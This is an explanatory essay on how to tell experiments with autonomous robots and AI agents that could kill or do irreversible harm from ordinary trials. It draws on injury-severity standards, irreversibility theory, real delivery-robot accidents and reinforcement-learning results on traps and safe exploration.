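# Telling experiments that can kill or cannot be undone from ordinary experiments in autonomous systems research

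## What separates a dangerous trial from an ordinary one?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, drones and AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer). Developers learn mostly by running these systems, seeing what goes wrong and changing something. This usually works well, but a few runs could kill someone or do permanent damage, and those need different planning. They can be hard to tell from ordinary runs because the machine and the software may be exactly the same.

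Suppose engineers write a new program for steering a delivery robot, about the size of a picnic cooler, round obstacles. They don't yet know that the program sometimes misses a small child who is crouching. In simulation, the robot drives through the outline of a child, the software logs a collision, and a new run begins a second later. In a fenced test area inside a hall, the robot knocks over a child-sized dummy and cracks a sensor housing, which takes an afternoon to repair. The engineers then run the same code on the pavement outside a primary school at home time. There the robot knocks over a child, who may land on grass or fall off the kerb.

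*孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) describes two accidents of roughly this kind in China. In 2024 a food-delivery robot in a restaurant knocked down a running child under four and split the skin above the child's eye. In June 2026 a robot dog struck a two-year-old girl on the forehead when she crouched to play with it, and the shop said it would put up a fence. Both robots were in commercial use, but a similar robot could injure a child in the same way during an experiment.

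A trial is one planned period of running a system to learn something, whether in simulation, in a laboratory or out in the world. Exposure means who or what the system can affect during the trial, and for how long. Severity is how bad an outcome would be, regardless of how likely it is. Containment means the physical or technical limits that keep a trial's effects inside a chosen boundary, such as a fence for a robot or a cut network connection for a program. When the engineers left the hall, they gave up their containment. Exposure went from some dummies to a crowd of children, and the worst outcome the fault could cause went from a cracked housing to a death.

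A written test plan can easily leave out the harm a failure could do. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and uses a restaurant robot as its running example. Following software standards, it describes a test case by the state beforehand, the input, the expected behaviour and the state afterwards. The robot starts in the kitchen and receives the coordinates of Table 3. It should drive there without hitting anyone or exceeding 0.8 metres per second, and stop within 0.3 metres of the table. Testers can run that case in a simulator or in a real restaurant. The four entries let them decide whether the robot passed, but don't by themselves specify how badly a failure could hurt diners nearby.

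### Failure as information

In an ordinary trial, failure is useful because engineers can change something and try again. Suppose they expect a robot to go round a dummy and it doesn't. They read the logs, change one thing, put the robot and the dummy back where they were, and rerun the trial. If the robot now goes round the dummy, the change is probably the reason, since nearly everything else stayed the same. A few hundred rounds of this can turn a poor program into a decent one, even if nobody started with a theory of what was wrong.

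This needs two conditions: the experimenter survives the failure, and the experimenter can restore the starting state.

Researchers rarely mention restoration because they take it for granted. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical implementations run thousands or millions of attempts, each from a fresh start. A fresh start takes no effort in simulation, but a real robot learning to close a door needs somebody to open it again after every attempt. The paper defines ε as the probability that a person resets everything at any given step, so the robot can expect a reset every 1/ε steps. Common benchmarks supply one every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of running. A person who checked on the robot every few hours or days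 would supply one every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. When the researchers made resets less frequent in simulated tasks, standard methods struggled and often got stuck, as did methods designed for learning without resets.

Real robots also depend on people for resets. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) describes robots that practise a task and then practise undoing it, so that they mostly reset themselves. In one real-world task, they switched between the two every 20 steps and got outside help only every 400. The method could in theory work without people, but the robots still needed a few manual resets to recover from certain states.

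Restoration is never exact. *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (2019) reports that a research robot's joints performed worse as the motors heated up, so no physical experiment could perfectly repeat another. In an ordinary trial, this is a nuisance that careful design can manage, for example by varying the order of the tests. "Restored" therefore only has to mean close enough to the original state, using resources the laboratory is willing to spend.

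The survival condition is the one that autonomy distorts. An early aviator who tested a bad wing was sitting under it. The engineers of the delivery robot may be watching from an office, and they will survive whatever happens at the school gate. Read literally, then, the condition holds on the pavement, which can't be right. Survival has to cover everyone whom the trial can reach, and restoration has to cover their bodies and property as well as the robot's position. An engineer can put the robot back at the gate in a minute. There is no such procedure for a child's spine. (Learning theorists call a situation that a learner can't leave, and in which it does permanently worse, a trap.)

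### Why autonomy makes the class harder to see

The engineers of a lift can list its actions, which are going up, going down, stopping and opening its doors, and consider how each might hurt someone. The designers of an autonomous robot have no such list, because the robot puts its actions together from what it senses at the time.

In late October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot in Tallinn drove onto a crossing in front of a city bus, reportedly against a red light. The driver braked hard and standing passengers fell. The transport company counted up to nine injured, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). Starship's explanation, which appears in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, lists several small circumstances. It was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up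 from the robot's position, and a light sensor wasn't working properly. The absence of vehicles approaching the robot may also have influenced its decision to cross. A designer might have anticipated any one of these, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have anticipated the combination.

How people get hurt matters as much as the cause, so exposure has to include people the robot never touches. FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* describes delivery robots that travel at about 5 miles per hour. A 40-kilogram machine at that speed carries roughly 100 joules, about what it would gain by dropping off a 25-centimetre step. That limits how hard it can hit someone, but passengers on a bus could still be hurt if the driver brakes to avoid it.

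A system may also change during the trial if it learns, that is, if its measured performance on a task improves with experience. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, explains in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that engineers certify safety-critical equipment on the assumption that it will never change, which is a good reason why aircraft autopilots don't learn. Once a system has learned something, its certificate no longer describes it accurately. Many researchers nevertheless want systems to change in this way. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), a design for machines that plan and carry out laboratory experiments, makes improvement during operation the goal and seeks to avoid systems that are frozen at deployment. The claim that "the code is the same" therefore needs qualifying. If the delivery robot keeps learning, the copies in the hall and on the pavement will differ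 within days, and a judgement made about the robot on Monday may not hold on Friday.

Meanwhile, fewer people are watching the robots. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that, after the Tallinn collision, Starship's head of operations said constantly monitoring several thousand robots was neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. Staff take over a robot when they need to. This is reasonable for a delivery service, but in a trial the first person to notice a new behaviour may be a passer-by.

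### Explorative experiments

Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati have examined how this unpredictability affects the idea of an experiment. Schiaffonati had already argued in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (2015) that the notion of a controlled experiment needs revising for computing in general. For *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, she and Amigoni reviewed 11 papers that had won awards at two large robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. They found demonstrations, measurements and comparisons, but hardly anything that fully met the standard of a controlled experiment, in which someone outside the system varies chosen factors and keeps the rest constant. They also found a good deal of informal exploration. One team had a robot help a person carry a table and observed what happened when the person paused halfway. Another gave a food-handling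 robot tofu, which it had not encountered in training.

They call this explorative experimentation, and their definition has four parts. The experiment tests an artefact that somebody built for a purpose. It aims to refine the artefact over repeated rounds and find its limits, rather than to test a general theory. The designers are often the experimenters too. And the experimenters can't control all the factors from the beginning, because they gain some of that control only after the artefact is in its environment.

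The last part matters most for danger. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, gives the example of several robots that search a building for victims after a gas leak. With one set of sensors the robots can communicate over long distances but move slowly, and with another they move fast but have to stay close together. She argues that nobody can say before the robots go in which set will find people sooner, because no method exists to predict it.

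Schiaffonati argues against simply putting robots out in the world to see what happens. Roboticists usually deal with unpredictability by trial and error, she writes, which doesn't suit fragile or critical systems, such as a flying robot that can't take many collisions. Machine learning has made the habit worse, because designers often respond to a trained model's failure by just trying a different family of models, whereas they could make an informed correction to a model they had written by hand. Simulation is of limited help, since researchers frequently can't say why a simulated result carried over to reality, and data from a tidy laboratory differ from what a robot meets outside. She wants robots to enter their real settings gradually, with monitoring, under ethical conditions she takes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. These include that there is no other reasonable way to learn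 the same thing, that the experimenters can stop the experiment, and that any harm is reversible or, failing that, that someone compensates for it.

Eleven prize-winning papers are a small sample, and Amigoni and Schiaffonati call their own definition primitive. But the much larger review by Chur and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They found that robot testing is "often ad hoc and experiment-driven", with developers picking the awkward cases from their own experience.

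The account does not sort trials by danger. Handing tofu to a robot and letting a robot drag an injured person out of a building are both explorative, because the category describes what the experimenters know, and they may know equally little in both cases. The account even seems to make classifying trials by danger impossible, because if only placing the robot in its environment reveals how it behaves, no one can tell beforehand whether the trial is dangerous.

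Classifying a trial as dangerous or ordinary takes much less knowledge than predicting its outcome. Even if the engineers can't predict what their robot will do at the school gate, they know that it will be heavy and moving, that four-year-olds will be within its reach, and that there is a road beside them.

### The working distinction

In an ordinary trial, the worst credible outcome is minor or can be repaired by the people running it. A high-consequence trial has a credible path to death, permanent injury or other serious harm that cannot be repaired. An outcome is credible, even if unlikely, when someone who knows the system and the place can describe step by step how it would happen without relying on a freak coincidence. Calling a trial high-consequence does not rule out running it.

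Neither definition covers a child's broken wrist, which heals but isn't minor and can't be mended by the engineers. Until a team decides how to grade such harms, it seems wise to treat a trial that could break a child's wrist as high-consequence, partly because the same fall could as easily injure the child's head.

A trial's class is a judgement about what could credibly happen, so it doesn't depend on what does happen. In April 2020 a Starship robot drove into the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn and left only scratches. Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* reported that the robot went on its way and that the transport company's spokesman said the incident had done no irreparable damage. In the Philadelphia case a truck hit a robot that had entered a crossing against the signal, and the robot rolled on with a bad wheel. In October 2026 much the same kind of error threw passengers to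 the floor of a bus. By the company's count its robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, though a bus could have been coming each time. Whether the result was scratches or injuries depended mostly on who happened to be standing up. These robots were working for delivery services, but the same reasoning applies to trials.

Even after an accident, the first report of injuries can be a poor guide to how serious the harm is. When a delivery robot knocked down a 73-year-old woman in Arizona, police noted that she looked hurt and had a cut about 10 centimetres long on her arm. Her lawsuit alleges a fractured spine and lifelong effects, according to Gazeta.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026). A team that graded its trials by the first report from the scene would have classed her injury as a cut.

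The judgement can also go out of date during a trial. Suppose the robot in the fenced hall gets a wheel stuck, and a technician climbs over the fence to free it while the program is still running. The engineers judged the trial on the assumption that nobody would be inside the fence, so their judgement no longer applies.

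## Which harms count as lasting or severe?

The child's broken wrist was hard to classify because an injury can be bad and still heal. Engineers who design factory machines, cars and weapons have had to grade injuries for decades, so their scales are a natural place to look for a dividing line. Three of the best-known scales differ on where that line falls.

### The scales engineers use

ISO 13849-1 is the international standard for safety functions on machinery, such as a light beam that stops a press when somebody reaches in. It has only two classes of injury: S1, "slight (normally reversible injury)", and S2, "serious (normally irreversible injury or death)", as given in *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. The engineer also judges how often or how long people are near the hazard (F1 or F2) and whether they could get out of its way (P1 or P2). A branching diagram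 turns the three answers into a level from a to e, which sets how reliable the safety function has to be. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, points out that the annex for choosing the level is informative, meaning it is not a requirement. The standard is geared towards stationary machines but expressly covers mobile ones.

The current edition of ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles, defines four classes of severity (ISO, 2018). S0 means no injuries, S1 means "light and moderate injuries", S2 means "severe and life-threatening injuries (survival probable)", and S3 means "life-threatening injuries (survival uncertain), fatal injuries". Engineers combine severity with exposure (E0 to E4), which is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and with controllability (C0 to C3), which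 is the chance that the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm. From E1 and C1 upwards, each step represents a factor of about ten. A table converts the three classes into a grade from A to D, where D requires the most care in design.

The grade in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

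Two features of ISO 26262 fit autonomous systems badly. It considers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that this implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design. But the delivery robot that misses a crouching child may be working exactly as designed. The paper also calls controllability potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody on board. A cautious team would assume C3, the worst class. ISO's members are now reviewing a third edition, and the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* lists its part on software as a draft.

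The US military's MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, and they cover more than injuries:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
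- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental impact, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

The Department of Defense last amended the standard in September 2023. The amendment mainly added language about harm to civilians and did not change these categories (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*).

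All three standards then combine severity with other factors, which makes the final rating unsuitable for sorting trials. In ISO 26262, a light injury in a very common situation (S1, E4, C3) adds up to 8, and so does a death in a situation that arises about a hundredth as often (S3, E2, C3). Both hazards get a B. That rating is reasonable for deciding how much effort to put into a braking circuit, but it doesn't show which hazard can kill. MIL-STD-882E has a similar matrix, in which a hazard that could kill but is "improbable" counts as a medium risk. AEDC, a U.S. Air Force test complex, groups the standard's medium and low risks together as "low", so a hazard that could kill someone can be labelled "low risk" there, with a squadron commander's approval and a review every three years. A team that wants to recognise high-consequence trials should check the severity class before it is combined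 with other factors.

### A crushed hand on each scale

Suppose a laboratory is testing a program that controls a robot arm with a powerful gripper. A technician reaches in every few minutes to swap the object the arm is handling. If the program closes the gripper at the wrong moment, it will crush her hand before she can pull away.

Under ISO 13849-1, a crushed hand counts as a serious injury (S2) because it normally doesn't recover fully. If someone often reaches into a robot arm's workspace (F2) and can scarcely avoid the harm (P2), the safety function that stops the arm must meet performance level e, the highest.

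ISO 26262 applies to the arm only by analogy, since ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) restricts the standard to series-production road vehicles. It does mention limbs caught in moving parts, and in those cases controllability is the chance that the person can get free or be freed by others. A person caught by the arm has almost no chance of either, so the controllability class is C3, and exposure is E4. Severity is harder to settle because the standard refers engineers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use mostly to rank injuries by their threat to life, and a crushed hand seldom kills. The injury is probably S1 or S2, depending on how bad the crush is, which gives a grade of B or C respectively.

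Under MIL-STD-882E, a permanent partial disability, such as losing the use of one hand, is critical, and a permanent total disability is catastrophic. US military accident rules count the loss of both hands as total disability, so a gripper accident that destroyed both hands would be catastrophic.

The differences are easier to see with a milder and a worse outcome on either side.

| Outcome of the gripper fault | ISO 13849-1 | ISO 26262 (by analogy) | MIL-STD-882E |
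|---|---|---|---|
| A broken finger that heals in six weeks | S1 | S1 | Marginal |
| A crushed hand that never works properly again | S2 | S1 or S2 | Critical |
| A fatal blow to the head | S2 | S3 | Catastrophic |

ISO 13849-1 puts the hand injury in the same class as the death. The other two scales separate them, though ISO 26262 may put the hand injury and the finger injury in the same class. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, also found that the risk levels of the car standard and the military one do not directly align, although they think engineers can use the car standard's methods to support compliance with the military one. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported "severity 2" unless the team names the scale.

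The line in ISO 13849-1 is the most useful for trials because it separates injuries that heal from those that don't. The definition of a high-consequence trial is based on the same distinction. The other two scales are still useful above that line, since a team that can't avoid all serious harm will want to know which harms are fatal.

This line puts the child's broken wrist in S1, because wrists normally heal. But the trial is still high-consequence, because ISO 26262 sensibly requires engineers to consider any reasonable sequence of events and to pick the higher class where there is reasonable doubt.

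### Bad harms and permanent harms

The three standards give little guidance on harms that involve neither injury nor a broken machine. ISO 26262 lets engineers assign S0, and therefore no grade, when the consequences are clearly limited to material damage. MIL-STD-882E can express a loss in money, but the amount doesn't show whether anyone can undo the loss. It helps to judge severity and reversibility separately.

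| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | A cracked sensor housing | A deleted log of one test run, with no backup |
| **Severe** | A city-wide robotaxi stoppage that clears in hours | Leaked medical records; a death |

Permanence alone does not make a trial dangerous. A deleted log cannot be recovered, but hardly anyone should mind losing it. Conversely, a stoppage that halts a city's cars can make thousands of people miss trains and appointments, even though the cars are moving again by evening.

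The stoppage's place in the table is less certain than the log's, because stationary cars can block an ambulance. The cell describes a stoppage that clears before anyone suffers lasting harm, and a team planning a trial would have to show that this is the worst credible case. It is also unclear how to add up many small losses. If 100,000 people each lose an hour, they lose more than 11 years in total and cannot get any of it back. Few people would call that equivalent to taking 11 years from one person's life, so adding up hours seems to miss something about the single large loss.

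The severity of a personal data leak depends on what the data reveals. Leaking a list of work email addresses is a nuisance, but leaking a list of patients with HIV could lead to people losing their jobs or expose them to violence. The harm can last because the laboratory cannot make an employer forget what the list revealed.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, makes the same separation for government regulation, treating potentially irreversible risks and potentially catastrophic ones as distinctive for different reasons. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he recommends that they buy an "option" to prevent it later, which means giving something up now to keep that choice open. When a harm would be catastrophic, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. Both kinds of advice apply to most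 high-consequence trials.

### What it takes to undo a harm

Harm is irreversible if it cannot be undone within the time that matters to those who suffer it, and without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. Because of these two limits, some harms that people might otherwise call reversible count as irreversible.

A harm can be reversible in principle but permanent in practice. A leak of medical records would be undone if everyone who had downloaded them deleted their copies, but nobody can find all the copies or check that they are gone. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are not enough, and he adds that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. Both conditions apply to the leak, and so does the difficulty of judging a remedy from outside.

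Whether damage can be reversed depends partly on who has to pay for the cleanup. If a robot punctures a drum of solvent, contractors can dig up the contaminated soil and replace it, and they probably will if the job costs $50,000. If the solvent has reached the groundwater and the cleanup costs $50 million, a small company will go bankrupt and the solvent will stay where it is. MIL-STD-882E ranks reversible environmental damage as less severe than irreversible damage, but the team still has to decide whose budget to assume when classifying damage as reversible.

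How quickly a failure must be repaired to prevent lasting harm depends on the people affected. Suppose an AI agent on trial in a hospital's control system switches off the power to a ward, and an engineer restores it after ten minutes. The lights work again, but a patient whose ventilator had no working battery may have suffered brain damage in the first five minutes. A team that measures recovery by when its own equipment is running again will miss that injury.

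A harm is still lasting if the hospital can recover from it but the patient can't. Money is the usual remedy, and the ethical conditions that Schiaffonati borrowed from van de Poel accept compensation where harm is not reversible. Compensation may be a reason to allow a trial, but it doesn't change how the harm is classified. If the woman in Arizona wins her lawsuit over the delivery robot, she will have money, but she will also still have a damaged spine if her account of the injury is right. Averages can mislead here too. ISO 26262 bases its severity classes on a representative sample of the people at risk, which makes sense for a car that might be sold anywhere, but a team running a trial at a school gate knows who will be there and can judge severity for them.

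Bergen (2016), in *Reversible Experiments*, treats nuclear energy as an experiment on society. For such an experiment to be reversible, he argues, people must be able to stop the technology's further development and use, and to undo its undesirable consequences. He concludes that geological disposal, the plan to bury highly radioactive waste deep in rock, meets neither condition. Decades of earlier decisions have locked countries into the plan, so stopping it would be difficult. Burial contains the waste but leaves it radioactive, and if somebody later invents a way to make it harmless, the waste will be harder to reach.

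Robotics laboratories rarely deal in such timescales, but both conditions still apply. An emergency stop button meets the condition about stopping but not the one about undoing, so a trial on a test rig that has one can still be irreversible. In the gripper example, the button might prevent further injury to the technician, but it would not undo the injury to the first hand.

The same caution applies to containment, which can keep harm from reaching more people but does not undo the harm inside the boundary. Containment is often the best anyone can do, but it can also hinder repair, as it did in the best-known accident with self-spreading software.

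### Copies that nobody can call back

Deleting digital data is easier to undo than almost any physical loss, because backups are easy to make and restore files exactly. Disclosure, however, is much harder to undo when the data is digital. A thief who takes a paper file has one copy, which the police can recover, but everyone who reads a leaked data file can make another perfect copy with almost no effort. Backups don't help with a leak, because the owner never lost the file.

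Like any other file, the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) can be hard to recall once people have copied them. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people went on sharing and modifying the model.

The severity of harm from released weights can change after the release, as people train the model further, connect it to new tools and find uses that its developers never tested. A leak of personal data may also get worse with time, but the owner of the data at least knows what was in the file. A laboratory that releases weights cannot take them back, and at the time of release it may not yet be able to describe their worst credible use.

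Some code can spread without people passing it on. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected perhaps 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to show that the network's security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely and attract little attention, and it did not destroy files.

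Morris had thought about how to limit the worm. Each new copy checked whether the machine was already infected and normally stopped if it was. But an administrator could have protected a machine by faking a positive response, so Morris made the worm install itself despite a positive response one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check. At that rate, a machine checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. Computers across the United States slowed down or crashed. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is only an estimate.

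When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Many sites had also disconnected to keep the worm out, so they could not get the fixes that programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere were distributing within a day. Bergen has the same worry about buried waste, but over a much longer timescale.

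The worm failed the condition about stopping almost as soon as Morris released it. It did much better on the condition about undoing, since most machines were working again within days. But the repairs were made by system administrators who had not agreed to take part, at a cost that the court put at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Because other people had to make the repairs, this was not an ordinary trial. It doesn't clearly meet the definition of a high-consequence trial either, because as far as anyone knows, nobody suffered serious permanent harm. ISO's rule about doubt seems right for this gap as well, because Morris could not have listed the machines his program would reach, so he could not know whether somebody's life depended on one of them.

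### If everything is irreversible

One objection to classifying experiments by whether they can be undone is that, strictly speaking, none can. Engineers who spend an afternoon repairing a sensor housing can't recover the time or the electricity they used. Sunstein (2010) acknowledges in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows one way. If "irreversible" applies to every trial, it can't distinguish trials that risk lasting harm from ordinary ones.

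Sunstein gives two narrower meanings of irreversibility that can separate these experiments from ordinary ones. The first concerns the choices that an act closes off. A team that pauses a road trial can resume it next week, but a team that publishes model weights can't make them private again. The second concerns losses that are different in kind from ordinary ones, or even unique, so nothing can replace what was lost. The death of a child is such a loss, while a broken sensor housing can be replaced with one that is just as good.

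A harm can be irreversible in one sense but not the other. Deleting a log removes the option of reading it later, but the log may have been one of thousands just like it. A death is irreversible in both senses, which is perhaps why it is the first example people give. The second sense seems to matter more for sorting trials, because it explains why the lost afternoon doesn't count. The first becomes important when a team doesn't yet know how bad a harm will be, as with the weights.

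The objection is right only that reversibility comes in degrees and that a team has to choose a threshold. No formula sets that threshold, but the team can make its judgement specific enough for someone else to check. Before calling a harm reversible, it can write down which earlier state it would restore, who would do the work, how long that would take and who would pay. The team could do this in one line for the cracked housing, but for the injury to the technician's hand it would struggle to name an earlier state it could restore.

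Delay can also do permanent harm. If the gripper program is meant for a surgical robot, patients the robot could have saved may die while the laboratory builds a better guard. So knowing that a trial could cause lasting or severe harm isn't enough to decide whether to run it.

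## Why does trial and error fail when mistakes are permanent?

When the engineers debug their delivery robot in the fenced hall, they assume they can continue after each mistake. Learning theorists usually make the same assumption, but some have worked out what happens when it is false.

A reinforcement learning program gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, from the rewards it receives. Theorists measure the reward lost during learning as regret, the total reward the best policy would have received minus the total the program received. The program succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

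Many algorithms explore by favouring whatever they have tried least. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the guarantees for such algorithms usually assume ergodicity, which means that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. They put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A crashed helicopter can't fly back to where it took off, so it violates the assumption. They argue that most physical systems also violate it and would break before they had explored much.

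### Two levers

Suppose a robot faces two identical-looking levers. It earns 1 point each time it pulls one of them. Pulling the other destroys the robot, so it earns nothing for the rest of the run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this kind to show that no algorithm can learn safely in every environment.

The proof uses two possible worlds, one in which the left lever is fatal and one in which the right lever is. Until the robot pulls a lever, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let p be the probability that its first pull is on the left lever, and q the probability that it is on the right. Then p + q is at most 1, and less than 1 if the robot might never pull either lever.

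Over T rounds, the best policy earns T points in either world. If the right lever is fatal, the robot earns at most pT on average, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. If the left lever is fatal, its regret is at least (1 − q)T. The two regrets add up to at least T, so in at least one world the robot loses, on average, at least half of what it could have earned, no matter how long it runs or how it is programmed. No method can guarantee a smaller average loss than tossing a coin. A robot that pulls neither lever survives but earns nothing in either world.

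If the bad lever simply gave no points, the robot could pull one lever and switch if it got nothing. It would lose at most one point in total.

A state like the one after the fatal pull is a trap. Theorists have often kept traps out of their results, either by assuming there are none or by resetting the learner at intervals. Some judge a learner only against the reward it could still earn from its current state. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that by that standard a learner in a trap succeeds, since nothing it does there could earn more. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees for very general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they spend a phase exploring at random.

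The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes one lever from another. With real levers, an engineer can inspect the wiring and usually read a manual, and doesn't need to push a robot off a kerb to know that it will fall. The proof rules out learning which actions are fatal by trial and error alone. That information has to come from another source, such as physics, old accident reports or a person who already knows.

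### Keeping a way back

A learner can use such knowledge to explore only places it can probably return from. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who lifts it slightly, puts it down again, and for a long time keeps it low enough that it would land safely if switched off.

They call a policy δ-safe if the helicopter can get home with a probability of at least δ when the experimenters recall it. They don't require a probability of 1, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break a physical system. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. So they replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly, though it also forbids some exploration that would have been safe. Their method could explore simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells,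 and they also tried it on a model of Martian terrain.

Some of their counterexamples also matter for planning real trials. A way back must exist, and the experimenters must know which way it is. If a rover drives down to a ledge where one track leads back up and the other ends at a cliff, a team that can't tell the tracks apart has an even chance of losing the rover. The same move can also belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one, so a list of forbidden moves won't always work.

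Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) built on this approach in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm starts from places known to be safe and expands outwards cautiously. They tested it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

However, the requirement to get home covers only the machine, so a helicopter that hits a bystander and then lands intact still meets it. As with the delivery robot, the state to be restored has to include people's physical condition.

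### Small risks add up

Research programmes consist of many trials, so even a small risk of killing someone in each trial accumulates. If each trial carries the same independent risk p, the chance of completing n trials without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 trials with a 1% risk each, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Risk per trial | No death in 10 trials | No death in 100 trials | No death in 1,000 trials |
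|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A team that plans 1,000 trials and wants the total risk to stay below 1% must keep the risk per trial below about one in 100,000.

The formula can mislead if the risks aren't independent. For example, a 1% risk might mean that the engineers are 99% sure their software has no fatal fault, and that the fault, if it exists, would kill someone on the first run. Then a team that gets through the first trial without a death will get through all of them, and the chance of no death in 100 trials is 99%. Most research programmes probably fall between this case and full independence, and such small risks are difficult to estimate from data.

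An average over single trials can hide how risk accumulates over repeated ones. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so a learner that maximises the single-trip average will choose the direct route, even though a robot that takes it many times is almost certain to be destroyed.

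Because a destroyed robot makes no further trips, the direct route's expected total after n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points. The safe route earns 80n points, which is more from the 23rd trip onwards. The direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, while the safe route's total keeps growing.

Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if the average over many robots at one moment equals the average over one robot's lifetime. They show how the two can differ with a betting game in which a player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with 100 and gets one head and one tail has 90, and only players with two heads are ahead after two rounds. In the long run almost everyone is ruined, while a few enormous winners raise the average. When researchers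 trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the game, it also learned a losing strategy.

The average over many robots may be the right measure for a company that can replace a robot, but it isn't much use to a pedestrian, who bears the full harm of a single accident.

### Asking someone who knows

A learner that can't safely find the fatal lever by itself can ask an advisor. Kosoy's learner has one extra action, which is to delegate the current decision to the advisor and watch what it does. The advisor can be quite bad at the task, provided it never makes the fatal mistake of entering a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action.

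The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, plans as if that hypothesis were true, and picks again after a set interval. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the learner delegates to the advisor. With the two levers, it has to delegate at the start because each lever is fatal under one hypothesis. When the advisor pulls the left lever, the learner discards the hypothesis that this lever is fatal and no longer needs to delegate.

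Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the ¾ power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations at most as the ¼ power. The planning horizon is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the learner. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the full bounds also include constants that increase with the number of hypotheses. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. This is a serious restriction because a robot on a pavement never sees exactly the same scene twice.

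Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations and change the objective. The learner tries to maximise its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. This chance is the product of the probabilities that each round's action avoids catastrophe, as with the 37% above. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the learner asks for help in an ever smaller fraction of rounds.

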